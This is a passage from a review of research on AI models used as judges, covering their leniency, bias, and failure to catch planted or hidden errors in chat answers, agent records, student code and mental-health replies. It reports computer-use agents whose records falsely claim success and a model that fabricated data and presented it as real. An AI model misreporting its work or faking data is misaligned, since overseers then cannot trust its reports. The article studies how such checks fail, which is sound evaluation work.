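| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
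|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest improvement came between the two smallest models. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the 1.7B model, no better than chance, to 61.7% with the 4B model, clearly better than chance. The next two increases in size, up to 32B, added only six more points in total. On PandaLM and Judge's Verdict, the 32B model did no better than the 1.7B model.

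Accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and none of the nine tests showed a reliable difference. Yang and colleagues ran eighteen such tests across both model families, each comparing two judges on the same examples. At the usual 5% threshold, eighteen tests would produce about one false positive on average, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B met it, on both LLMBar and the Arena sample.

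These results show that a developer can't assume a model with a higher version number is a better judge. The other upgrades may still have made a difference. A real gain of two points is hard to detect with 419 examples, and several small gains could add up to a larger one that the tests would miss, because they compared only neighbouring models.

A lack of room for improvement also cannot explain all the flat results. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge already agreed with the labels about as well as humans did. But on PandaLM, the best judge's agreement after correcting for chance was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for human annotators, and the Qwen3 models scored even lower.

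The best judge also changed from test to test. GLM-5.1 led on two of the four, MiniMax-M2.7 on one and mimo-v2-pro on one. Ranking the judges by their average score would not have shown this.

Stronger judges showed less bias. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of the LLMBar pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped, while the MiniMax models did so on 12% to 15%. Across the eight main judges, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.96. Part of that link is automatic, since a judge that changes its answer when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of its line, still reversed about one verdict in seven when only the order changed.

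### Finding errors planted in research work

Most of the tests so far concern short answers. AI systems now also do long research tasks, in which they search the web, read sources and write a report. Developers use AI judges to grade the whole process. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice errors in this kind of work.

They began with records of research tasks and finished reports, then had a language model insert a single error into each. Some errors were in the system's reasoning, such as a shallow reflection on what it had found. Others were in its use of tools or in the report itself, such as missing evidence. Two people checked that the altered version contained the intended error and the original didn't. This produced 140 pairs with reasoning errors, 132 with tool-use errors and 200 with report errors.

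The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The table lists some of the fourteen judges and the share of planted errors each one detected.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
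| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best scores were 45.7% for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. These are better than guessing, because equal marks count as a failure and a judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 scores zero. Qwen3-32B scored zero on reasoning errors, most likely because it gave both versions the same mark nearly every time. The test therefore measures whether a judge lowers its mark when something has gone wrong, which matters a great deal when there is only one report to grade.

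General capability was a poor predictor of how well a model detected errors. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, detected 64 of the 140 reasoning errors, while Claude Opus 4.7, a flagship model from 2026, detected 27. That difference is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini also beat GPT-5.4 on reports, but only by eleven cases out of 200, which chance could easily explain. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming and tool use, came first on tool-use and report errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for programming and tool use may help models detect errors, but they call for a controlled test.

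Changing how the judge received the work made about as much difference as changing the model. When the judge examined individual steps instead of the whole record, GPT-5.4's detection of reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to one. Qwen3-32B also improved, from zero to 21%, but stayed well behind. So some of what looks like a lack of capability comes from the difficulty of finding an error in a long document.

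Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those research systems make on their own. The strongest judges tested are from early 2026, so the exact percentages will become outdated sooner than the difference between kinds of error.

### A threshold, then gains that depend on the task

Below some level of capability, a model can't work as a judge. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on tasks such as recognising harmful advice or a leaked personal detail. They excluded seven that couldn't reliably return a verdict in the required format. Of the remaining models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, they kept only Qwen2.5 7B because the others made too many mistakes.

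Above that level, size didn't reliably predict which models would qualify either. Qwen2.5 14B did well, while Gemma 2 27B and the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral failed to qualify. The study suggests that many small models are unsuitable even for fairly simple verdicts, but it doesn't establish a universal minimum size, because the researchers chose the pass marks themselves and one person supplied the correct labels.

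The threshold also depends on how difficult the task is. The smallest model that Jayarao and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, judged 83% of ordinary chat comparisons correctly when it reasoned first. On difficult chat and on safety, it stayed below 50% with or without reasoning. Better instructions may not make up for a judge's lack of capability. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, a study of emotional-support conversations, that a more concrete rubric removed most of the disagreement among strong judges but barely helped Qwen2.5-7B.

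*Variation in Verification* gives the clearest evidence of when extra capability helps a judge above the threshold. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard problems it barely rose, and for hard reasoning problems in ordinary language there was no meaningful relation. A developer can therefore expect a stronger judge to help with grading moderately difficult work. The best model available may have the smallest advantage over a cheaper one on the hardest work, where people are most likely to use it.

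## How often do leading models pass work that is wrong?

How often leading models pass wrong work depends heavily on the task. In a 2026 test of agents that operate computers, the most accurate judge accepted about one failed attempt in nine. In a 2025 test of feedback on student programs, most judges accepted at least three quarters of the invalid comments. In a third study, on chatbot replies to people in distress, one commercial judge flagged failures three times as often as another that graded the same replies.

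### Feedback on student programs

The error rates for the lenient judge in the earlier worked example come from Jain and colleagues. Their study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected the programs and commented on the lines that needed changing. The same models then judged all the comments, including their own.

Experts labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment counted as valid if it identified a real problem, suggested an improvement or only explained the code. It was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to something that wasn't in the student's program. The published counts add up to 5,973 comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Of these, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that didn't exist.

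The judges had a good deal of help, including the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the corrected program. The prompt included instructions to find the student's mistakes first, compare the two versions and only then mark each comment valid or invalid, with a short reason. It also included a warning that the comments might be wrong.

Most of the judges still caught no more than 25% of the invalid comments, while accepting at least 96% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stricter judge in the earlier comparison, caught the largest share of invalid comments of the fourteen (a TNR of 53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid ones (a TPR of 83.8%). AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore group that ran the study, says all fourteen models had a high TPR and a low TNR, but Gemini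 2.5 Pro is an exception to both.

The judges also tended to miss the same errors. They unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. All fourteen missed the same quarter or so of the invalid comments (the paper's text gives 26% and a figure caption gives 29%). If their mistakes were independent, with thirteen judges each catching 15% of the invalid comments and Gemini 2.5 Pro catching 53.5%, all fourteen would miss only about 6%.

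The set-up may have contributed to these shared misses. The same model wrote both the comments and the corrected program shown to the judge. If that model had misunderstood the student's mistake, its correction and its comment could both be wrong and still match. The prompt also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which might make a judge more deferential. Jain and colleagues used this one prompt throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much either feature mattered.

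### Why lenient judges produced small errors in the totals

The judges usually overestimated the quality of a model's feedback, but the largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 points. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate probably came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, given its low TPR.

A judge that approved every comment would have given a total only 7.2 points too high, because so few comments were invalid. A developer who picked the judge with the most accurate totals could easily choose one that missed most errors.

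The judges also failed to give a usable verdict on about 9.7% of the comments, often because they garbled the format or did not reproduce the comment they were judging. Larger models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1 made these errors less often, so size seems to have helped with following the format. Repairing the data reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5%.

### Arena ratings and error detection

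Jain and colleagues also plotted each judge's TNR against its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which rises when people prefer the model in a comparison. Several highly rated models had a low TNR, meaning they were poor at catching errors, and AICET concludes that "High Elo rankings do not predict good judgement".

The plot supports only the claim that a high rating doesn't guarantee good error detection, not that highly rated models are worse at it. Most of the judges scored below 25% regardless of rating, and the one well above the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a flagship model. The paper doesn't report a correlation, and one calculated from fourteen points would depend heavily on Gemini's result. Arena votes also reflect what people like in a chatbot, which is only loosely related to debugging Python.

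Newer models have since replaced all fourteen judges, including the most recent, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which came out in 2025. The error rates describe these fourteen judges on this task and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

### Computer agents that claim success

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on the work of computer-use agents. These are models that operate software as a person would, by clicking, typing and reading the screen, to do tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet or planning a route on a map. The judge sees a record of screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, and decides whether the agent completed the task.

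Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted tasks in web browsers, on Android phones, and on Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people independently labelled each attempt. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. Even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding or checking it on the computer. The judges' instructions contained the same rule.

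The final set had 440 successful attempts and 579 failed ones, so a judge that approved everything would be right 43% of the time. Twenty-seven models judged the attempts using the full text of each record and the last five screenshots. The table shows results for six of the models, with separate results for 284 hard attempts.

| Judge | Successes accepted (TPR) | Failures caught (TNR) | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
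|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance arises because there were more failures (579) than successes (440). A judge with the same error rate on both would make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 was close to even-handed, accepting 11% of the failures and rejecting 9% of the successes. GPT-5.2 was strict, rejecting more than a quarter of the successes.

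Most of the hard attempts were ones the human labellers had disagreed about, and many were failures whose records read like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 60 of the 198 hard failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught only three of them. A judge that rejected every hard attempt would have matched Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy of 69.7%. Sun and colleagues chose these attempts to be difficult and to include a high share of failures, so the results show how judges handle deceptive cases, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

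Claude Opus 4.8 was about ten points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard attempts, but it was not necessarily better at telling success from failure. If the bell curves for successes and failures are equally wide, d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.0 for Opus and 1.2 for Sonnet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The criterion, c, which measures strictness, was almost exactly zero for Opus and −0.72 for Sonnet. On this reading, Opus scored higher because it was stricter about what it passed, and 70% of the attempts were failures.

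### What the judges missed

Two thirds of all the judges' mistakes consisted of accepting an unfinished task. This was the most common kind of mistake for every judge, and made up at least 48% of each one's errors. (A language model sorted the mistakes into types, and people checked its work.)

In one case, the task required the agent to run a particular command in a terminal window. The command never appeared on the screen, but the agent's account implied it had completed the task. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though its inputs were visibly nonzero.

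Sun and colleagues found the same tendency on OSWorld, an older set of computer tasks with programs that check the outcome. Wrong acceptances made up 88% of the eight judges' combined errors. Once an attempt passed 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and their false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The checking programs also make mistakes, so some of the acceptances counted as wrong may have been right.

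The researchers changed the record one part at a time to find out what the verdicts depended on. Giving the judges different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same record, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts.

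Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and that this is why a confident claim of success misleads them. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second, though plausible, isn't established by the experiment. Removing the text made the judges less accurate, so on balance the text helped them. Removing only the reasoning, while keeping the list of actions, lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Much of what the judges used was therefore the record of the agent's clicks and typing, which is better evidence than its commentary. A more direct test would delete or reverse the agent's closing claim and change nothing else.

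The problem occurred even though the prompt warned judges that the action history "may incorrectly claim success or failure". More reasoning helped the best judges very little. A higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while more reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the weakest judges, by 2.8 points.

Training had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small and very lenient model, on almost 100,000 examples of verdicts that strong judges agreed on, then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. The share of failures it caught rose from 60% to 86%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 99% to 87%. Under the equal-width assumption, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, but c moved from −1.02 to almost zero. The model apparently learned to apply a stricter standard, which raised its balanced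 accuracy by seven points.

### Replies to people in distress

In both of these studies, experts could say fairly definitely whether the work was right. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, looked at work where this is much harder. They wrote 20 scenarios in which someone talks to a chatbot about their mental health, for companionship or for coaching. The conversation becomes more difficult as it goes on, for example because the person reveals a crisis or starts to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

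Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each went through every scenario five times, producing 3,000 replies. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the same prompt to grade every reply from 0 to 5 on six qualities. Gemini gave the highest average overall score, 4.56, followed by GPT at 4.05 and Claude at 3.67. The table shows how often each judge gave a failing score on the three qualities most closely tied to safety.

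| Quality | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping healthy boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Giving safe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

These figures show how many replies each judge flagged. They are not true negative rates, because most of the 3,000 replies have no expert score to check them against. From the table alone, Gemini could be missing failures or Claude could be flagging failures that aren't there.

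A psychologist graded a sample of the replies, 173 of which also had complete scores from all three judges. On crisis handling, Gemini's scores averaged 1.89 points above his, while GPT's were 0.11 below and Claude's 0.40 below. On boundaries, Gemini's scores were half a point above his, and the other two judges' were more than half a point below. On advice, Gemini's scores almost matched his, and Claude's were a full point lower. The psychologist acknowledged that his medical background made him lenient about advice, so Gemini's close match there doesn't necessarily mean it graded well.

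Two of the three judges were therefore stricter than the expert on all three safety qualities. Excessive approval on these qualities was largely confined to one judge, which doesn't fit the idea that AI judges generally approve too much.

### Warmth that doesn't help

The results for empathy were different. The scoring guide set a maximum score of 3 for replies that express warmth without responding to what the person needs. In the cases where the judges and the psychologist disagreed most, all three judges gave such replies 4 or 5, while he gave them 1 or 2. Claude's average empathy score was still slightly lower than his, so it must have scored other replies too harshly, and the two errors offset each other in the average.

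The judges also agreed poorly with the psychologist about which replies were more empathetic. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.35, Gemini 0.05 and GPT 0.02.

The most serious example involved a user at immediate risk of self-harm. The chatbot replied warmly but didn't direct the user to emergency help or involve a parent who was there. Gemini gave the reply 5 for crisis handling and 5 for empathy. The psychologist gave it 0 for empathy, while the strictest of the three AI judges gave it 4. The written reasons from the GPT and Claude judges included the chatbot's failure to respond strongly enough, but their marks were still high, as with the Thai bar exam essay. An Anthropic model wrote the reply, so bias towards its own model family doesn't explain Gemini's scores.

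The judges were much more cautious when deciding whether the user was in crisis. The psychologist saw a crisis in 6.9% of the sampled conversations, GPT in 8.1%, Gemini in 9.8% and Claude in 14.5%. Claude reported 15 crises that the psychologist didn't see and missed two that he did. Gemini reported eight that he didn't see and missed three. The same model can therefore report too many crises and still be too lenient in judging how a chatbot handled them.

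### How much of Gemini's leniency was self-preference?

Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini scored replies from Google's model 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, and they call this self-preference. Most of this gap is probably general leniency. Across all 3,000 replies, Gemini scored 0.70 points above the average of the other judges, which implies a gap of about 0.56 points on replies from other models. The remainder of the 0.99 points, a little over 0.4, might be self-preference.

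The same adjustment changes the result for Claude. The paper reports no self-preference for Claude, because Claude scored Anthropic's replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. But Claude was 0.64 points stricter than the others overall, so it must have been about 0.9 points stricter on replies from OpenAI and Google. Relative to its usual standard, Claude was easier on its own family, and by more than Gemini was. This could still reflect a real difference in quality that Claude was better at noticing, but checking that would require more expert grading.

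The expert evidence is thin, since all of it comes from one psychologist who helped design the test. The crisis-handling comparison rests on only about 11 replies, so a few more could change Gemini's 1.89-point offset considerably. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than the other two judges. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models from OpenAI or Google. Keeman and Keeman also released their own judge with the paper, which gives them some interest in showing that commercial judges do badly.

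### The same judges on different work

The computer-use test by Sun and colleagues included the three judges that graded the mental-health replies, so the judges' leniency can be compared on two kinds of work.

| Judge | Average score for mental-health replies (out of 5) | Successful computer tasks accepted | Failed computer tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.05 | 82.5% | 87.2% |
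| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | 97.5% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | 95.5% | 74.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was lenient on both mental-health replies and computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge of mental-health replies but about as lenient as Gemini on computer tasks, with a criterion of −0.55 to Gemini's −0.53. GPT-5.4 mini ranked between the other two on mental health and was the strictest of the three on computer tasks. A judge's leniency on one kind of work is evidently a poor predictor of its leniency on another.

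The task also explains much of the difference between the computer-use test and the programming study. Better models cannot fully explain the better results of 2026, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both studies. They caught 69% and 74% of the failed computer tasks, respectively. On the programming study's student feedback, no judge caught more than 53.5% of the errors, and most caught 25% or fewer.

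A likely reason is that some wrong work is easier to recognise. Many computer agents fail in obvious ways, such as getting stuck, whereas a wrong comment on a program can sound as sensible as a right one. When Sun and colleagues looked only at the hard attempts, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 69% to 17%, which is within the range of most judges on student feedback.

In all three studies, judges did worst when the work looked successful. The invalid comments came with a corrected program, the failed agents reported that they had finished, and the inadequate replies sounded kind. Better models helped in the computer-use test, where Claude Opus 4.8 caught four times as many of the hard failures as GPT-4o. But it also rejected about three times as many of the hard successes, so part of that improvement came from rejecting more work overall.

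## Are the most capable models the most lenient?

When researchers have several models judge the same work, the more capable models are more often the stricter ones. One study found that its strongest model was its most lenient judge, but only on one of its two tests.

The claim is about how lenient models are relative to each other, so the strictest judge in a group can still pass a lot of bad work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest in its group, yet it accepted nearly half of the invalid comments on student programs.

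To test whether the most capable models are the most lenient, a researcher needs measures of each model's capability and leniency, and preferably a ground truth to check the marks against. Few studies have all three. Without ground truth, a low average mark could mean either that the judge is strict or that it found more of the faults.

### The strongest model was the most lenient judge on one test

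The best evidence for the claim comes from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), in which five models answered the same questions and then each marked every answer. The study measured a model's capability by the average mark the whole panel gave its answers, and a judge's leniency by how far its marks were above the panel's. It had no ground truth, so it couldn't detect a bias that all five judges shared.

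The first test was MT-bench, a set of general questions by Zheng and colleagues, which the judges marked out of 10. The second was MindEval, which simulates 50 ten-turn mental-health support sessions with an artificial patient. The judges marked each session from 1 to 5. The table shows the average mark each model received from the panel and the average mark it gave as a judge.

| Model | MT-bench: received | MT-bench: gave | MindEval: received | MindEval: gave |
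|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.99 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 7.55 | 3.93 | 3.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 7.79 | 4.43 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.79 | 3.40 | 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 7.96 | 2.48 | 3.75 |

On MT-bench, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score and was also the most lenient judge. Its lead over GPT-5.2 was tiny but didn't depend on its own generous scoring, since the three judges made by neither Google nor OpenAI also scored Gemini higher, at 8.56 to 8.40.

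However, GPT-5.2 was about as capable as Gemini by this measure but was the strictest judge of the five. Llama 3.3 70B was the second most lenient but ranked fourth in capability. Across the five models, the rank correlation between capability and leniency was 0.10, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

On MindEval, the correlation between a model's capability and the marks it gave was −0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest model and gave the lowest marks, even though it scored its own sessions generously. The two weakest models gave the highest marks. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

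Gemini's average mark on MindEval was the third highest among the five judges, slightly below the panel's, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as one of the harshest. It was harsh mainly towards the weaker models. It gave Qwen's sessions 1.69, against the panel's 2.48, but gave Claude's sessions 4.72, against the panel's 4.43.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "Strictness does not track model capability". That fits the MT-bench results well, but on MindEval strictness did track capability, in the opposite direction to the claim.

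### Seven models grade data science projects

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested more recent models in a larger exercise. Seven models did an assignment designed for third-year statistics students. Each had to choose a research question, download and analyse suitable data, and write a short paper. The same models then graded the projects against a 26-item rubric, using the project files and a record of whether the code had run. A project received zero overall if it broke certain rules, such as the rule against made-up data.

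A model's capability score was the average mark its final projects received from the other six graders. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 94%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 93%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, received 45%, and GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 36%.

The two best writers were also the two strictest graders. Opus 5.5 gave an average mark of 55% and GPT-6 Sol gave 57%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 4.5 both gave 78%. Apart from Haiku, the graders largely agreed on which projects were better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, and differed mostly in how high they marked.

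The largest gap in scores was over Haiku's own work. All seven models graded its 21 first submissions. Opus 5.5 gave them an average of 2%, GPT-6 Sol 0% and Haiku itself 54%. In the main experiment, 15 of the 21 received zero because Haiku had generated the data and presented it as real.

Self-preference doesn't fully explain why Haiku was so generous. In a separate test, Alexander replaced the data download in a good earthquake project with random numbers, but the project still claimed that its data came from the US Geological Survey. The other six graders gave this version zero, but Haiku gave it 100% in all three gradings. Another model must have written the project, because none of Haiku's final submissions used that earthquake data.

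Haiku's main weakness, though, was poor discrimination rather than leniency, since it passed fabricated data and failed legitimate projects. In the main experiment, it gave zero to seven of the 21 first submissions it graded. Three of these were its own, and most of the other graders also gave them zero. The other four came from other models, and no other grader gave any of them zero.

### The strict graders compared with teaching assistants

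There is no ground truth for checking the marks the models gave each other's projects, but Alexander also had the seven models grade 56 projects by real students that human teaching assistants had already marked. The rubric for this comparison had 22 items and was worth 100 points, and the models had no record of whether the code ran.

| Grader | Mark for its own projects | Average difference from teaching assistants (points) | Correlation with teaching assistants |
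|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | −26.9 | 0.68 |

Every model gave lower marks than the teaching assistants did, and the models that wrote best gave far lower marks. The rank correlation between capability and leniency was about −0.7. GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest writer, was an exception because it marked more strictly than three better writers.

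If the teaching assistants' marks are correct, the most capable models were much too harsh. But the assistants may have been generous, as people often are when they mark students' work. The correlations avoid part of this problem, because they don't change if a grader takes the same number of points off every project. By this measure, Opus 5.5 agreed most closely with the assistants and Haiku least. GPT-6 Sol, the harshest grader, had the second-lowest correlation.

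Low marks also don't prove that a grader found the faults. Alexander planted six further errors in the earthquake project, one at a time, including a wrong headline result and a missing part of the statistical model. Opus 5.5 gave the unchanged project 82% and the six altered versions an average of 82%. It didn't lower its mark for the wrong headline result. GPT-6 Sol lowered its mark by about five points on average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than one.

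This test used a single project, and some of the errors, such as a broken reference to a table, deserved only a small deduction. But a wrong main finding is a serious error, and neither the strict Opus 5.5 nor the lenient Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised it.

### Model size, leniency and accuracy across 25 judges

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tested a wider range of models, with 25 judges evaluating transcripts of customer-service agents. The researchers told an agent to behave well, adequately or badly on one quality, such as friendliness, and paired transcripts of the same task at two of these levels. Two models then removed pairs in which they couldn't detect the intended difference, leaving 1,000. Both models had also produced some of the transcripts and were among the 25 judges. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with the intended order in 85% of the pairs that passed the filters.

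Each judge scored every transcript separately from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the better transcript got the higher score, and counted ties as errors. They measured leniency as the judge's average score. The pairs show which transcript is better, but not what score either should get.

Claude Opus 5 was both the strictest judge, with an average score of 0.32, and the most accurate, ordering 85% of the pairs correctly. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was the most lenient, with an average score of 0.80, and the least accurate, at 37%. Across all 25 judges, leniency and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.73. For the 15 models with published sizes, size and accuracy had a correlation of +0.73.

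These two correlations suggest that larger models are stricter, but the paper doesn't report that relationship directly. The rank correlation between size and leniency for the 15 models is −0.70, calculated from the paper's published scores.

This result depends almost entirely on five models with more than 500 billion parameters, all released between June and August 2026. Their average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, while the other ten models averaged between 0.62 and 0.80. Those ten had between 2 and 400 billion parameters, and their size and leniency were essentially unrelated (correlation of −0.03). Llama 4 Maverick, the largest of the ten, was the second most lenient of all 25 judges.

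The link between leniency and accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts ties as errors. Qwen3-4B gave both transcripts the same score in 57% of the pairs. When it gave different scores, it ordered the pair correctly 85% of the time, close to Claude Opus 5's 89%. The pairs it separated were probably easier than average, so these figures probably understate the gap between the two models.

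Lenient judges tend to produce more ties because they give many transcripts similar scores near the top of the scale. Tie rates correlated with accuracy at −0.95, much more strongly than leniency did. Telling a lenient judge to lower its scores might therefore do little to improve its accuracy unless it also used more of the scale.

### Grading student programs

Greater capability can go with more lenient grading among one company's models and stricter grading among another's. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models score 6,081 answers from tests in an introductory programming course as 0, 0.5 or 1. The teachers who originally marked the tests gave an average score of 0.73.

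All 18 models were stricter than the teachers. The most lenient, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave an average of 0.61, and the strictest, GPT-4.1 nano, gave 0.29.

The study does not measure capability separately, but most of the models belong to families with larger and smaller versions. Anthropic's larger models were stricter. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.42, compared with 0.61 for Haiku, although Haiku was also an older model. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the larger models were more lenient, with averages of 0.29 for nano, 0.43 for mini and 0.48 for the full model. The GPT-5 family followed the same order with much smaller differences, from 0.38 to 0.41. Among Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the largest model's average fell between those of the two smaller ones.

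Newer releases were usually stricter than older ones of the same kind. The average fell from 0.51 for GPT-4o to 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for GPT-5, and from 0.49 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed most closely with the teachers, scoring 0.47 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both scored 0.38. The measure penalises a difference between the model's average mark and the teachers', so a lenient model has an advantage when the teachers are lenient too. Haiku's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at recognising correct programs.

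Jukiewicz also compared each model's grades with the most common grade among all 18 models. By this measure, Haiku had the second-lowest agreement, at 0.66, and Opus 4.1 had the second-highest, at 0.89. But the standard is circular, because models that share a mistake would all appear correct. The study can't establish whether the models were too harsh or the teachers too generous.

Jukiewicz cites earlier grading studies in which GPT-4 was often stricter than human markers, while GPT-3.5 tended to be more lenient. One of these studies, by Jiao and colleagues in 2025, classed Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1 as harsh markers. These results also fit the pattern of stronger models marking more strictly, but in the Polish legal exam described earlier, GPT-4o gave every paper a higher mark than the human examiners did.

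### Borderline cases and trivia questions

In the human rights test by Raad and colleagues, judges given the same instructions differed widely in leniency. A positive Alignment Leniency Score means a judge accepted more borderline answers than it rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored −24.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash −10.0, Grok 4.1 Fast +5.8 and Fanar +81.6. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered Fanar's score to +52.2 but did not change the order of the judges.

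On this test, the more lenient a judge was on borderline cases, the more clear violations it missed. GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the clear violations, Gemini 82%, Grok 79% and Fanar 26%.

Raad and colleagues didn't measure the judges' capability, and all four are small or fast models, so their results aren't a direct test of the claim. They do show that a lightweight model can be strict. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is older than the other two commercial judges, yet it was the strictest of the four.

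The trivia test by Thakur and colleagues is older, but it has the most reliable ground truth of these studies because human graders agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct. The judges that agreed best with people tended to reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Weaker judges accepted about as many correct answers but caught far fewer wrong ones, so they were more lenient toward wrong answers.

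Llama-3 70B, the judge closest to the human graders, seems to be an exception. The earlier estimates imply that it rejected only about 1% of correct answers and passed about 12% of wrong ones. The study also measures capability only by how well a model judged, so it can't show whether models better at answering trivia were stricter.

### What the studies show together

The table brings the results together. A negative correlation means that the more capable models were stricter.

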